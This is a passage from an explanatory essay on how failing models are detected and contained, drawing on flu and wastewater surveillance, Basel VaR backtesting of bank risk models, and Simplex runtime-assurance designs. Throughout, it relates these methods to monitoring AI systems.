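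Outsiders could spot a large error quickly. *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013) plotted public data available on 26 January 2013 and found a gap of 6.3 points, more than two weeks before *Nature* reported the problem. The smaller bias of the previous season attracted little attention until *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer and colleagues, March 2014) described it, more than two and a half years after it began.

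Outsiders had a much harder time finding the cause or getting the model corrected. Google had a good reason to keep the queries secret, since publishing one had already distorted searches for it, but the secrecy also prevented independent checks. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's past estimates contained the 2008 model's results. When they tried to report the inconsistencies through Google's feedback form, they got a reply saying that the company could not answer, and they failed to reach any of the engineers.

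The CDC could publish figures that contradicted Google's, but only Google could correct or withdraw its estimates. None of the three papers by Google's staff specifies how large an error would require either step, so even a valid alarm in 2011 would not have triggered a set response.

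## How early does disease surveillance detect change in a population?

Google had no set response to errors in its flu estimates, but public health agencies employ people to investigate alarms. Many agencies use *syndromic surveillance*, in which they look for signs of an outbreak before doctors have confirmed a diagnosis. These signs include emergency visits for fever, calls to health helplines, drug sales and absences from work. Agencies check them daily or almost daily, hoping to spot an outbreak sooner than they would from laboratory reports.

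### From infection to response

In 2004, a CDC working group set out how to evaluate such systems. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, list ten milestones between exposure to a disease and the public health response. They fall into six stages:

1. *Onset.* An infected person develops symptoms after the incubation period.
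2. *Seeking care.* The person buys medicine, stays off work or sees a doctor.
3. *Reporting.* A shop or clinic records this, processes the data and sends them to the health agency, in some cases only once a week.
4. *Analysis.* The agency sorts the records by type of illness and runs an algorithm that may raise an alarm.
5. *Investigation.* Staff decide whether the alarm justifies collecting more data, and find out whether there is an outbreak.
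6. *Action.* The agency warns doctors, offers vaccines or takes other measures.

How soon a signal can appear depends partly on the data chosen. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*, a systematic review, describes a Dutch study of respiratory illness in which absences from work rose first. Hospital figures rose a week later, visits to doctors and pharmacies after two weeks, and deaths and requests for laboratory tests after three.

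The CDC has acknowledged that the timeline does not define a single measure of timeliness, so studies time different parts of it and their results are hard to compare. Detection delay, as defined for the routing example, ends with the alarm in stage 4, but harm continues until stage 6. If the routing staff need ten days to investigate an alarm and change the advice, another 5,000 cars in excess of the bridge's limit will cross it.

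### The Farrington algorithm

Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, tested several algorithms that health agencies use. One is Farrington Flexible, which Public Health England, then the national health agency, used for weekly counts of infections. They adapted it to daily data, so that it works as follows:

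1. Add up the counts for the last seven days. Every total then contains one of each weekday, which matters because some services get twice as many reports at weekends.
2. Fit a model to past totals, usually from the last five years. The logarithm of the expected count is a constant, plus a steady trend, plus an adjustment for the time of year. The year has ten seasonal levels.
3. Give less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks do not raise the expected level.
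4. Calculate the expected count μ for the current week and an upper limit U that counts should rarely exceed by chance.
5. Compute the score (y − μ)/(U − μ), where y is the actual count, and raise an alarm if it is at least 1.

If the model expects 100 cases and the limit is 130, a count of 136 scores 1.2 and sets off an alarm.

Weekly totals dilute a sudden rise, because six of the seven days may come before it. RAMMIE, which Public Health England developed for daily data, instead checks each day's count separately, using a model that accounts for weekdays, months and public holidays.

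The CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System, or EARS, needs much less history. Its C2 version compares the latest count with the average of seven days that ended three days earlier, and raises an alarm if the count is more than three standard deviations above that average. It doesn't adjust for the season, and its moving baseline can hide a slow change, as monthly retraining did in the routing example. If visits average 100 a day and grow by 1% a day, the latest count should be only about 6% above the baseline. With ordinary chance variation, the count would have to be about 30% above the baseline to raise an alarm.

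### Performance in simulated outbreaks

Noufaily and colleagues simulated 16 types of data, chosen to represent the more than 12,000 series that Public Health England analysed daily. They ran 100 seven-year simulations of each type and added a roughly three-week outbreak to the final year of each. The table shows how often each algorithm raised an alarm on days outside these outbreaks.

| Algorithm | Share of days with a false alarm | Equivalent per series per year |
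|---|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible | 1.9% | 7 days |
| EARS-NB (a regression version) | 3.1% | 11 days |
| RAMMIE | 4.7% | 17 days |
| EARS-C1 | 7.8% | 28 days |
| EARS-C2 | 16.6% | 61 days |
| EARS-C3 | 18.8% | 69 days |

Among the algorithms with few false alarms, RAMMIE was the most likely to detect an outbreak and typically did so two to three days sooner. But at its average false alarm rate, it would produce about 560 false alarms a day across 12,000 series. Some of the study's false alarms were responses to simulated seasonal epidemics, which the study did not count as outbreaks to detect.

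*A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018) reports that only about 0.8% of statistical alarms in England, or one in 125, lead to public health action, so staff have to dismiss nearly all of them.

They also measured how long detection takes, by adding simulated epidemics to baselines built from English surveillance data. To limit the effect of false alarms, they counted an epidemic as detected only after alarms on three days in a row. The system detected every simulated flu pandemic. With data from family doctors, the fastest source, the median delay was 102 days for the slowest-spreading strain, 61 days for the middle one and 47 days for the fastest. By then, between 9,400 and 14,200 people had symptoms, or roughly 0.02% of England's population.

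Most of this delay occurs because the epidemic grows gradually. In the simulation, over 90% of patients who sought care did so within two days, and the data arrived daily, but the system still could not detect the epidemic until the extra cases stood out from normal variation. A pandemic that began in July took about a week less to detect than one that began in November, when ordinary winter illness hides the first cases.

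Colón-González and colleagues also simulated outbreaks of cryptosporidiosis, a diarrhoeal disease, after three days of contamination in a public water supply. The smallest outbreaks exposed about 850 people a day and the largest about 8,500. In a large city, family doctors' data revealed 14% of the smallest outbreaks and 84% of the largest. In two more rural areas, the figures were about 62% and nearly 100%. Emergency department data revealed none of the outbreaks, even in a simulation where every department reported, because so few people with mild diarrhoea go there. The smallest outbreaks that the system could detect half the time made 700 to 1,300 people ill. Detection took about 18 days or more, and the researchers doubted that detecting an outbreak so late would still be useful.

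Other evaluations found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, surveillance detected up to half of simulated attacks before a doctor diagnosed the first case, but settings sensitive enough to detect a substantial share gave frequent false alarms. In *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, the Solomon Islands' system detected 12% of simulated outbreaks that caused a small rise in patients and 41% of those that caused a very large one, with a false-alarm rate of 11%.

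*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared CUSUM with EARS on real records of a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. CUSUM was better at finding the outbreaks that epidemiologists considered significant, but EARS was faster when an algorithm caught an outbreak within its first week.

### COVID-19 in wastewater

Infected people can shed the COVID-19 virus in their faeces whether or not they see a doctor. Wastewater monitoring can therefore skip the second stage of the delay, and early in the pandemic it often gave a few days' warning. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* used CUSUM charts and found that virus levels in wastewater peaked an average of 5.2 days before reported cases. Across the studies cited in *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection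 Dynamics*, the lead ranged from about one to 28 days.

*Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* (Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) is the longest of the recent studies, covering Montpellier in France from July 2020 to November 2025. The researchers shifted the wastewater series backwards and forwards in time to find the lag that best matched each health indicator. During the pandemic, wastewater led hospital admissions by 8 to 12 days. The lead varied from wave to wave, and in the first Omicron wave, emergency visits rose before the wastewater signal did. Liabeuf and colleagues stress that they measured these leads in retrospect, so the results do not show that anyone could have forecast admissions at the time.

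Wastewater's lead over new diagnoses can also disappear as the population changes. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*, a review, describes a study in Ottawa and Hamilton, Canada. Before mass vaccination, the wastewater signal led new diagnoses by 5 to 10 days. Afterwards it had no lead, although its correlation with new diagnoses became stronger.

More recent data from Sweden also show no consistent lead of wastewater over reported cases. *Evaluation of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 surveillance for monitoring COVID-19 trends and early warning* (Ohlson, Rehn and colleagues, 2026) compared weekly samples from 19 treatment plants with reported cases from July 2023 to December 2024. During a seven-week rise in cases, the national correlation between wastewater and cases was 0.99 in the same week, but only 0.64 between wastewater and the following week's cases. When the three-week wastewater trend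 grew by more than 10% a week, cases were also rising that fast 74% of the time in Stockholm and 68% nationally.

Weekly sampling could miss a lead of a few days. Reported cases are also an imperfect standard because few people were getting tested by then, so some apparent false alarms may have been real increases in infection.

The number of infections that a given wastewater reading indicates can change. Liabeuf and colleagues cite a model in which people infected with Omicron shed 50–60% less virus than people with earlier variants. If so, the same reading would mean at least twice as many infections. A monitor that still used the earlier shedding rate would underestimate infections because its own model was out of date.

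The evidence for other respiratory viruses is mixed. *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater*, a German study, could not clearly establish a wastewater lead for either virus. It cites some studies that found a lead of about ten days, many that found no consistent lead, and one in which wastewater lagged behind flu surveillance by about a week.

### Measles outbreaks found and missed

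Measles gives a clearer test of early warning, because where the disease is rare, even one detection is informative. *Retrospective Analysis of Wild-Type Measles Virus in Wastewater During a Measles Outbreak* (Falender, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Oregon wastewater sample from 3 April 2024 contained the virus, ten weeks before the first confirmed patient fell ill. But nobody tested the samples for measles until July and August 2025, after the outbreak had ended, so they gave no warning. The researchers did not sequence the virus, so the early detections may not have belonged to the same outbreak. Health officials reported eight more cases after the last positive sample.

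Live monitoring has had varied results:

- In Colorado, Jensen, Gidfar and colleagues (2026), in *Wastewater Surveillance for Measles Virus During a Measles Outbreak*, report that wastewater tested positive in early August 2025. Officials learned of two cases in the same area during the following week.
- In Wisconsin, a laboratory detected the virus on 5 February 2026, three days after the plant took the sample. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* reports that the state health department learned of a confirmed case later that day.
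- In Ontario, Corchis-Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Wastewater Surveillance to Track Resurgent Measles Outbreak, Ontario, Canada, 2025*, found that wastewater tracked weekly cases but did not warn of the outbreak's onset. Monitoring began only after doctors had reported cases, and tests of stored samples did not reveal an earlier signal. Many homes in the area also use septic tanks, so their waste reaches the plant late.

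These are individual cases, and researchers may be more likely to publish successes. Buehler and colleagues recommended that health departments record how they detected every known outbreak, including those they noticed late. Without such records, nobody can calculate what share of outbreaks a system finds first.

### Applying this to AI systems

An AI operator has some advantages over a health agency. The routing system records each driver's response immediately, while a health agency has to wait for people to see a doctor and for clinics to send data. The routing system also covers all its users, whereas the surveillance system covered only 7% of English emergency attendances when Colón-González and colleagues studied it.

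The later stages are harder. When flu-like illness rises, a laboratory can test patients for flu. A traffic counter can confirm that the bridge is overloaded, but no comparable test shows that drivers have lost trust in the advice. For a system that gives medical or financial advice, the harmful change may be hard even to define. If staff can't check whether an alarm is real, they will find it difficult to dismiss 124 out of 125 alarms safely.

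A new AI system also lacks the five years of data that the Farrington algorithm normally uses. Its operator could start with a method like EARS-C2, which needs little history, but would get more false alarms and could miss a slow loss of trust. Seasonal patterns from before deployment may not help, because the system can change them. Monitoring a social model will therefore probably have longer delays and higher error rates than those reported for disease surveillance, except where the operator can measure the dangerous behaviour directly.

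AI developers have begun to publish related figures. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally.

These figures describe what people write to ChatGPT, not what happens to them afterwards or whether ChatGPT contributed to their distress. They also leave out other kinds of reliance, such as no longer checking ChatGPT's answers. To detect change, OpenAI would need to publish the same measurements regularly and set a level that triggers an investigation.

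Rare signs are also hard to count. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could greatly affect its estimates. Suppose 0.15% of users show a sign, and the software finds all of them but also wrongly flags another 0.1% of users, so the reported rate is about 0.25%. If a software update doubles the share of users wrongly flagged, the reported rate rises by 40%, to about 0.35%, even though the users have not changed.

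## How do banks and their supervisors detect failing models?

Health agencies mostly let their staff decide how to respond to each alarm, but bank supervisors have fixed much of the response in advance, at least for the models that large banks use to measure their trading risk. These models forecast how much a bank could lose when the prices of its shares, bonds and other holdings move. They are social models because prices depend on what people buy and sell, although supervisors approve them based on their past performance, not a proof.

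*Value-at-risk*, or VaR, is a loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If its one-day VaR at the 99% level is $50 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. A day when the loss exceeds the forecast is an *exception*. The forecasts matter to supervisors because they help determine how much capital the bank must hold. Capital is money from the bank's shareholders that can absorb losses.

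### The Basel test

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards that national regulators then adopt. Under the Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. It makes one count with its actual results and another with the results it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions. The larger count puts the bank in one of three zones and sets a multiplier for its capital requirement.

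| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | green | 1.50 |
| 5 | amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | red | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. The zone boundaries have not changed since the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which used multipliers from 3 to 4.

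If exceptions are independent and each day has probability p of producing one, the chance of exactly k exceptions comes from the binomial formula:

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01, and the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. If the forecast really covers only 98% of days, p is 0.02, and the model stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. Both results match the Committee's 1996 tables, which the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* reprints. The same tables give the chances for worse models.

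| Days the forecast really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee chose three zones because no single threshold gives both a low chance of rejecting a correct model and a low chance of accepting each of these inaccurate ones. In the amber zone, a bank can avoid a higher multiplier only by showing that its model is sound.

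The table describes a model that has been wrong for the whole year. When a correct model goes wrong, the 250-day window at first contains mostly data from before the change, with an average of 2.5 exceptions. If coverage drops to 98%, the average count rises by only 0.01 a day and takes 250 days to reach five. If coverage drops to 95%, it takes about 63 days. The 1996 framework requires a formal count only once a quarter, which can delay detection by up to three more months.

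A sequential test would not need a fixed window, but a record of exceptions gives any test little evidence. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between exception rates of 2% and 1% is 0.0039 per day. By the corrected formula used for the routing example, a CUSUM set to give one false alarm in ten years would need roughly 430 trading days to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. If daily results are normally distributed, that rise means that their standard deviation has grown by 13%. A CUSUM that used the size of every result would then have a divergence of 0.017 per day and would need about 170 days.

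### What a count of exceptions misses

In 1995, Paul Kupiec proposed a test of whether the exception rate x/n, for x exceptions in n days, is consistent with the promised rate p. It compares how well the two rates explain the data:

LR = 2[x ln((x/n)/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − p))].

Kupiec's test rejects the model at the 5% significance level if the test statistic is above 3.84. With 250 days and p = 0.01, this happens if there are seven or more exceptions, or none. The Basel test never penalises a bank for having too few exceptions, but Kupiec's test can detect forecasts that are too cautious.

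Neither test accounts for when the exceptions occur. Five exceptions in one week are more worrying than five spread over a year, because they suggest that the model has not adjusted to a change in the market. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the chance of an exception after an ordinary day with the chance after another exception. Five exceptions in a row within 250 days give a test statistic of about 31, far above the critical value of 3.84. Five isolated exceptions give 0.2, but so do five on alternate days, because the test compares only consecutive days. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) looked further back, using data from individual trading desks, and found that exceptions in the past ten business days helped predict new ones.

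All these tests treat a loss just over the forecast the same as one ten times as large. The 1996 framework lets supervisors consider the size of the losses, but size does not affect the zones.

The current Basel rules add a test called *profit-and-loss attribution*, which asks whether the risk model includes everything that affects a desk's results. Each day, the bank calculates the desk's profit or loss on unchanged positions in two ways, once with the risk model and once with the systems that the traders use. It then compares 250 days of these results using two measures:

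- The Spearman correlation measures whether the two series rank the days in the same order. It must be above 0.80 for the green zone, and a value below 0.70 puts the desk in the red zone.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It must be below 0.09 for the green zone, and a value above 0.12 puts the desk in the red zone.

The second measure is necessary because a correlation can hide an error of scale, as it did with Google Flu Trends. A risk model that showed half of every profit and loss would have a perfect rank correlation, but the largest gap would be about 0.16 for normally distributed results. The test also includes ordinary days, so the bank can find a missing risk before it causes a large loss. However, the test compares two of the bank's own calculations, so it can't detect an error that both share.

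### The exceptions of 2007

The market for US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) began to collapse in the summer of 2007. The trade-press report *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* lists the exceptions that five banks disclosed. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reports an increase in the third quarter.

| Bank | Exceptions | Level of the forecast | Earlier exceptions |
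|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 16 | 99% | none since 1998 |
| Credit Suisse | 7 | 99% | two in the first half of 2007 |
| Bear Stearns | 10 | 95% | one before the crisis |
| Goldman Sachs | 5 | 95% | one in the first half of 2007 |
| Lehman Brothers | 3 | 95% | none earlier in 2007 |

A correct forecast at the 99% level should produce fewer than one exception per quarter on average, so 16 was far too many. But the years without any were also a sign that the model was wrong. If UBS's losses had exceeded its forecast independently on 1% of days, the chance of no exceptions from 1999 to mid-2007 would have been less than one in a billion. The model had looked safe because its forecasts were too cautious for ordinary trading.

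Lehman's three exceptions gave no warning of its bankruptcy a year later. A correct 95% forecast should produce about nine in three quarters.

UBS's largest losses came from positions that its model treated as almost riskless. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes about $50 billion of "super senior" securities built from mortgage debt. These securities had top credit ratings and were first in line for repayment. UBS considered them neutral for VaR, so they did not appear in its key risk reports. UBS also left out of these reports positions it regarded as fully hedged, even when the hedge covered only the first 2–4% of losses. Senior managers did not know how exposed the bank was until early August 2007. By mid-2008, UBS had written down about $42.8 billion.

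The exceptions therefore came too late to stop UBS from building up these positions. They also triggered a weak remedy. In the red zone, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4, which adds a third to the capital requirement, but the VaR model had assigned little capital to these positions.

UBS had other warnings. Its research analysts published evidence that the subprime market was deteriorating, though they did not expect top-rated securities to be affected. After losses at an in-house hedge fund, a risk committee ordered a review of whether the investment bank had similar exposures, but the results arrived only after the crisis had begun. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission admits that supervisors also failed to recognise the risks in time. It began investigating UBS in January 2008, found that the bank had broken the requirement of proper business conduct, and monitored the bank as it repaired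 its risk controls.

### March 2020

When COVID-19 reached Europe and the United States, prices moved more in a day than on almost any day of the 2008 crisis. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports 57 exceptions at nine of the largest US banks in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 per bank. BNP Paribas had nine, more than it had during the whole global financial crisis, according to *BNP incurs nine VAR breaches in Q1*.

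The US still used the multipliers from 3 to 4, under which the exceptions would have raised banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion, about 9% of their market-risk capital. US regulators first froze the multipliers at their end-of-2019 values, then excluded every exception from 6 to 27 March. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) let banks temporarily offset the effect of new exceptions (Vester and Lovegrove, 2020, *PRA statements on approach to VAR back-testing exceptions and exposure value*).

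The regulators feared that raising capital requirements while banks were losing money would make the banks lend and trade less, which could deepen the downturn. Responding to the alarm could itself have caused performative drift, because the banks' reaction would have changed the markets that the models describe.

To find out whether the models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues ran several standard models on a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best one re-estimated market volatility every day and still had six exceptions. A version with week-old data and parameters from 2019 had 11. They concluded that unusual markets, not poor models, were the main cause. They also note that the comparison has a weakness, because banks tend to make cautious forecasts, which may have reduced their exceptions.

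The Basel Committee had allowed for such a case in 1996. A single sudden change in the market can cause many exceptions, so supervisors may respond by requiring the bank to update its model quickly. This allowance is reasonable when deciding whether to punish a bank, but it is irrelevant to whether a safety proof still holds. The bridge in the routing example is overloaded even if no other model would have predicted the change in drivers' behaviour.

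Smaller shocks since then have had less effect. In April 2025, after the US announced new tariffs, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two exceptions each, according to *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*. Deutsche Bank's 250-day count rose to four, still in the green zone.

### Rules for managing models

Banks also use models to decide who gets a loan, value assets and detect money laundering. Many of these models do not produce a daily forecast that supervisors can check, so supervisors rely more on rules about how banks manage them. In the US, the main document for 15 years was SR 11-7, issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It called for validation by people with no stake in the model's approval, and for a review of each model at least once a year.

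On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main ideas:

- *Independent validation.* Experts with enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get changes made, examine the model's design and compare its output with real results. This usually happens before first use.
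- *Ongoing monitoring.* The bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when its products, clients, data or markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may adjust or rebuild it.
- *Limits on use.* If an urgent need forces the bank to use a model before validation, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. Using a model for a new purpose calls for further analysis.

The new guidance is looser than the old. It sets no fixed interval for reviews, and it puts more weight on how rigorous the validation is than on which part of the organisation the validators work in. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

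For now, the US guidance on failing models also excludes generative AI and AI agents, the AI systems whose effects on people are hardest to predict. The agencies call these systems novel and rapidly evolving, and plan to ask the public for information about how banks use them.

The UK's equivalent is the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements. The PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework. The statement's five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the harm when a model performs badly. The fifth principle comes closest to what Dalrymple and colleagues want from a runtime monitor and backup, because under it the PRA expects banks to have procedures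 for restricting a model or correcting its output.

### The standardised approach as a fallback

Like a Simplex design, the Basel rules for trading desks specify in advance a fallback and when to switch to it. A desk with an approved model can use it to calculate its capital requirement. If the desk loses that right, it has to use the *standardised approach*, which replaces the bank's own estimates with the Basel Committee's formulas and risk weights.

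Either of two failures triggers it:

1. The desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in 12 months, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level.
2. The desk falls into the red zone of the profit-and-loss attribution test.

To get its model back, a desk has to reach the green zone of the attribution test and meet the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months. Keeping a model is easier, because a desk that falls into the amber zone keeps its model but has to hold extra capital. If desks with approved models account for less than 10% of a bank's capital requirement for market risk, the whole bank loses the right to use its models.

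The limit of 12 exceptions detects only serious failures. According to the Committee's binomial table, a desk whose losses exceed its 99% forecast on 5% of days, five times the intended rate, stays within the limit 52% of the time. Supervisors can also suspend the switch in a crisis that affects many banks.

The fallback changes how much capital the bank must hold but does not close the desk or sell its positions. This works because the harm is a financial loss, which capital can absorb.

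### The incentive to avoid alarms

Banks produce both the forecasts and the results that supervisors check them against. The Basel rules limit some obvious ways to cheat. If a day's forecast or result is missing, the day counts as an exception, and banks must document and explain every exception.

The multiplier alone does little to discourage a bank from understating its risk, and the threat of losing permission to use its model is a much stronger deterrent. Suppose daily results are normally distributed and a bank lowers all its risk estimates by 12%, which reduces the coverage of its VaR forecast from 99% to 98%. Its average multiplier rises from about 1.53 to 1.66, but its average capital requirement is still about 4% below an honest bank's. If the bank halved its estimates, the multiplier would almost certainly reach its maximum of 2, but the requirement would still be about a third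 lower.

In practice, banks have often overestimated VaR. Abboud and colleagues cite earlier research which found that their forecasts were too cautious both before and after the 2008 crisis. They explain that banks are cautious because underestimating VaR hurts them more than overestimating it.

Cautious forecasts protect a bank by making it hold more capital, but they also make the test less sensitive. If a bank sets its forecasts 30% too high, normally distributed results should produce an exception only about once in three years. Market volatility could then rise by 30% before exceptions became as frequent as they should be with a correct model. The bank would lose its margin for error during that rise, but it would stay in the supervisor's green zone.

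## How does the Simplex design switch to a safe fallback?

The Basel rules can wait for repeated losses before they switch a trading desk to its fallback, but a robot or an aircraft needs a switch that works before the first crash. Control engineers build such switches with the *Simplex* architecture, which has three parts:

- The *main controller* normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network or a human pilot.
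- The *fallback controller* is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in time.
- The *decision module* checks the system at short intervals and chooses which controller is in charge. Engineers have to prove this part correct too.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design in the 1990s. An early account is *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). One purpose was to let engineers upgrade control software while a machine was running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated this on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha described the design again in 2001, and Crenshaw (2008) treats it as a general way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the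 features of the other.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system related to Simplex saved a pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn during a training flight over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision avoidance system then took control, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

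### Braking before a wall

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. The brakes reduce the speed by 5 m/s every second, so the car needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. At 20 m/s, that is 40 metres.

A car 10 metres from the wall at this speed will certainly hit it, so checking only whether the car has crashed would catch the problem too late. The decision module has to check whether the car is in the *recoverable set*, the set of states from which the fallback controller is guaranteed to keep the system safe. Here, a state is a distance d and a speed v, and the recoverable set contains every state with d > v²/10.

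Even that check is not enough if the module waits until the car reaches the boundary before switching. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the main controller can accelerate by up to 3 m/s². At 41 metres from the wall, the car is still in the recoverable set. But by the next check it may have travelled 2 metres and sped up to 20.3 m/s. It then needs 41.2 metres to stop and has only 39, so it hits the wall at nearly 5 m/s even if the fallback brakes fully.

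The system therefore switches to the fallback unless the car will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the main controller does until then. At 20 m/s, the fallback must take over once the distance is less than 43.2 metres, because the car could travel 2.0 metres before the next check and then need 41.2 metres to stop.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) applies the same kind of margin to groups of robots. Each robot has its own two controllers and decision module. Neighbouring robots equally share the job of keeping apart, so they don't have to agree on their moves. The proof covers the group only if every robot uses the design.

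Switching back needs a wider margin. If the car returned to the main controller as soon as the rule allowed, it would brake for only one 0.1-second step, and the two controllers could keep alternating. Mehmood and colleagues therefore require enough room for several steps of the worst possible action. With ten steps, the car in the example returns to the main controller only after slowing to about 0.5 m/s.

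In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) instead keep the fallback in control for a minimum time. Their delivery robot has to stay within a metre of its planned path along a pavement. The main controller learned to steer by trial and error, and the fallback is an established method that steers towards a point further along the path. In simulations the robot stayed safe and performed about as well as leading methods, and preliminary field tests supported this.

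### The safety argument and its premises

The proof that a Simplex system stays safe is an induction over the checks:

1. The system starts in the recoverable set.
2. Suppose it is in the recoverable set at one check. If the decision module keeps the main controller, the switching rule ensures that the system is still recoverable at the next check. If the module hands over, the fallback keeps the system in the recoverable set by definition.
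3. The system is therefore in the recoverable set at every check, and that set contains no unsafe states.

The argument never mentions how the main controller works, so engineers can replace or retrain it without repeating the proof. They do need four premises:

- *The state is known.* If the distance reading can be a metre too high, the car has to switch a metre earlier.
- *The model of the plant is correct.* The plant is whatever the controllers control, here the car. If it brakes less well than the model assumes, v²/10 is the wrong formula.
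- *The fallback is proven.* It must keep the car in the recoverable set from every state in that set.
- *The switch is fast enough.* If a handover took 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, the car would have to switch at 56.6 metres instead of 43.2.

Underestimating the recoverable set is safe but makes the fallback take over too early, while calculating the set precisely can take too long on a moving robot. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compute recoverable sets for different driving conditions in advance, and the robot combines the relevant ones as it drives. The decision module can also choose between several fallback controllers. It took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control decisions. The system stayed safe when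 the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

### Black-Box Simplex

Proving a fallback controller safe in advance is often difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the fallback's plan while the system runs. Each step works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
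2. The fallback controller extends it into a plan, such as "drive on for 0.1 seconds, then brake until the car stops".
3. The decision module simulates the plan. For a system with random disturbances, it computes every state the plan could lead to.
4. If the plan stays safe forever, it replaces the stored plan. If it doesn't, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old one.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

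The induction now shows that the plan is always safe. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module only replaces it with another safe plan, so the system stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. A module that rejected every new plan would satisfy this theorem too, so the researchers also prove that the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to stay safe, the fallback always finds a suitable plan, and the module always accepts it.

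Tests of Black-Box Simplex used simulated groups of F-16s steered by neural networks. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew them directly. With Black-Box Simplex, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

The decision module still needs an accurate model to simulate each plan. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this too demanding, because conventional control theory also needs one. That is reasonable for an aircraft, because engineers can measure its dynamics, but the accuracy of a social model is in doubt.

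### Checking that the motion fits the model

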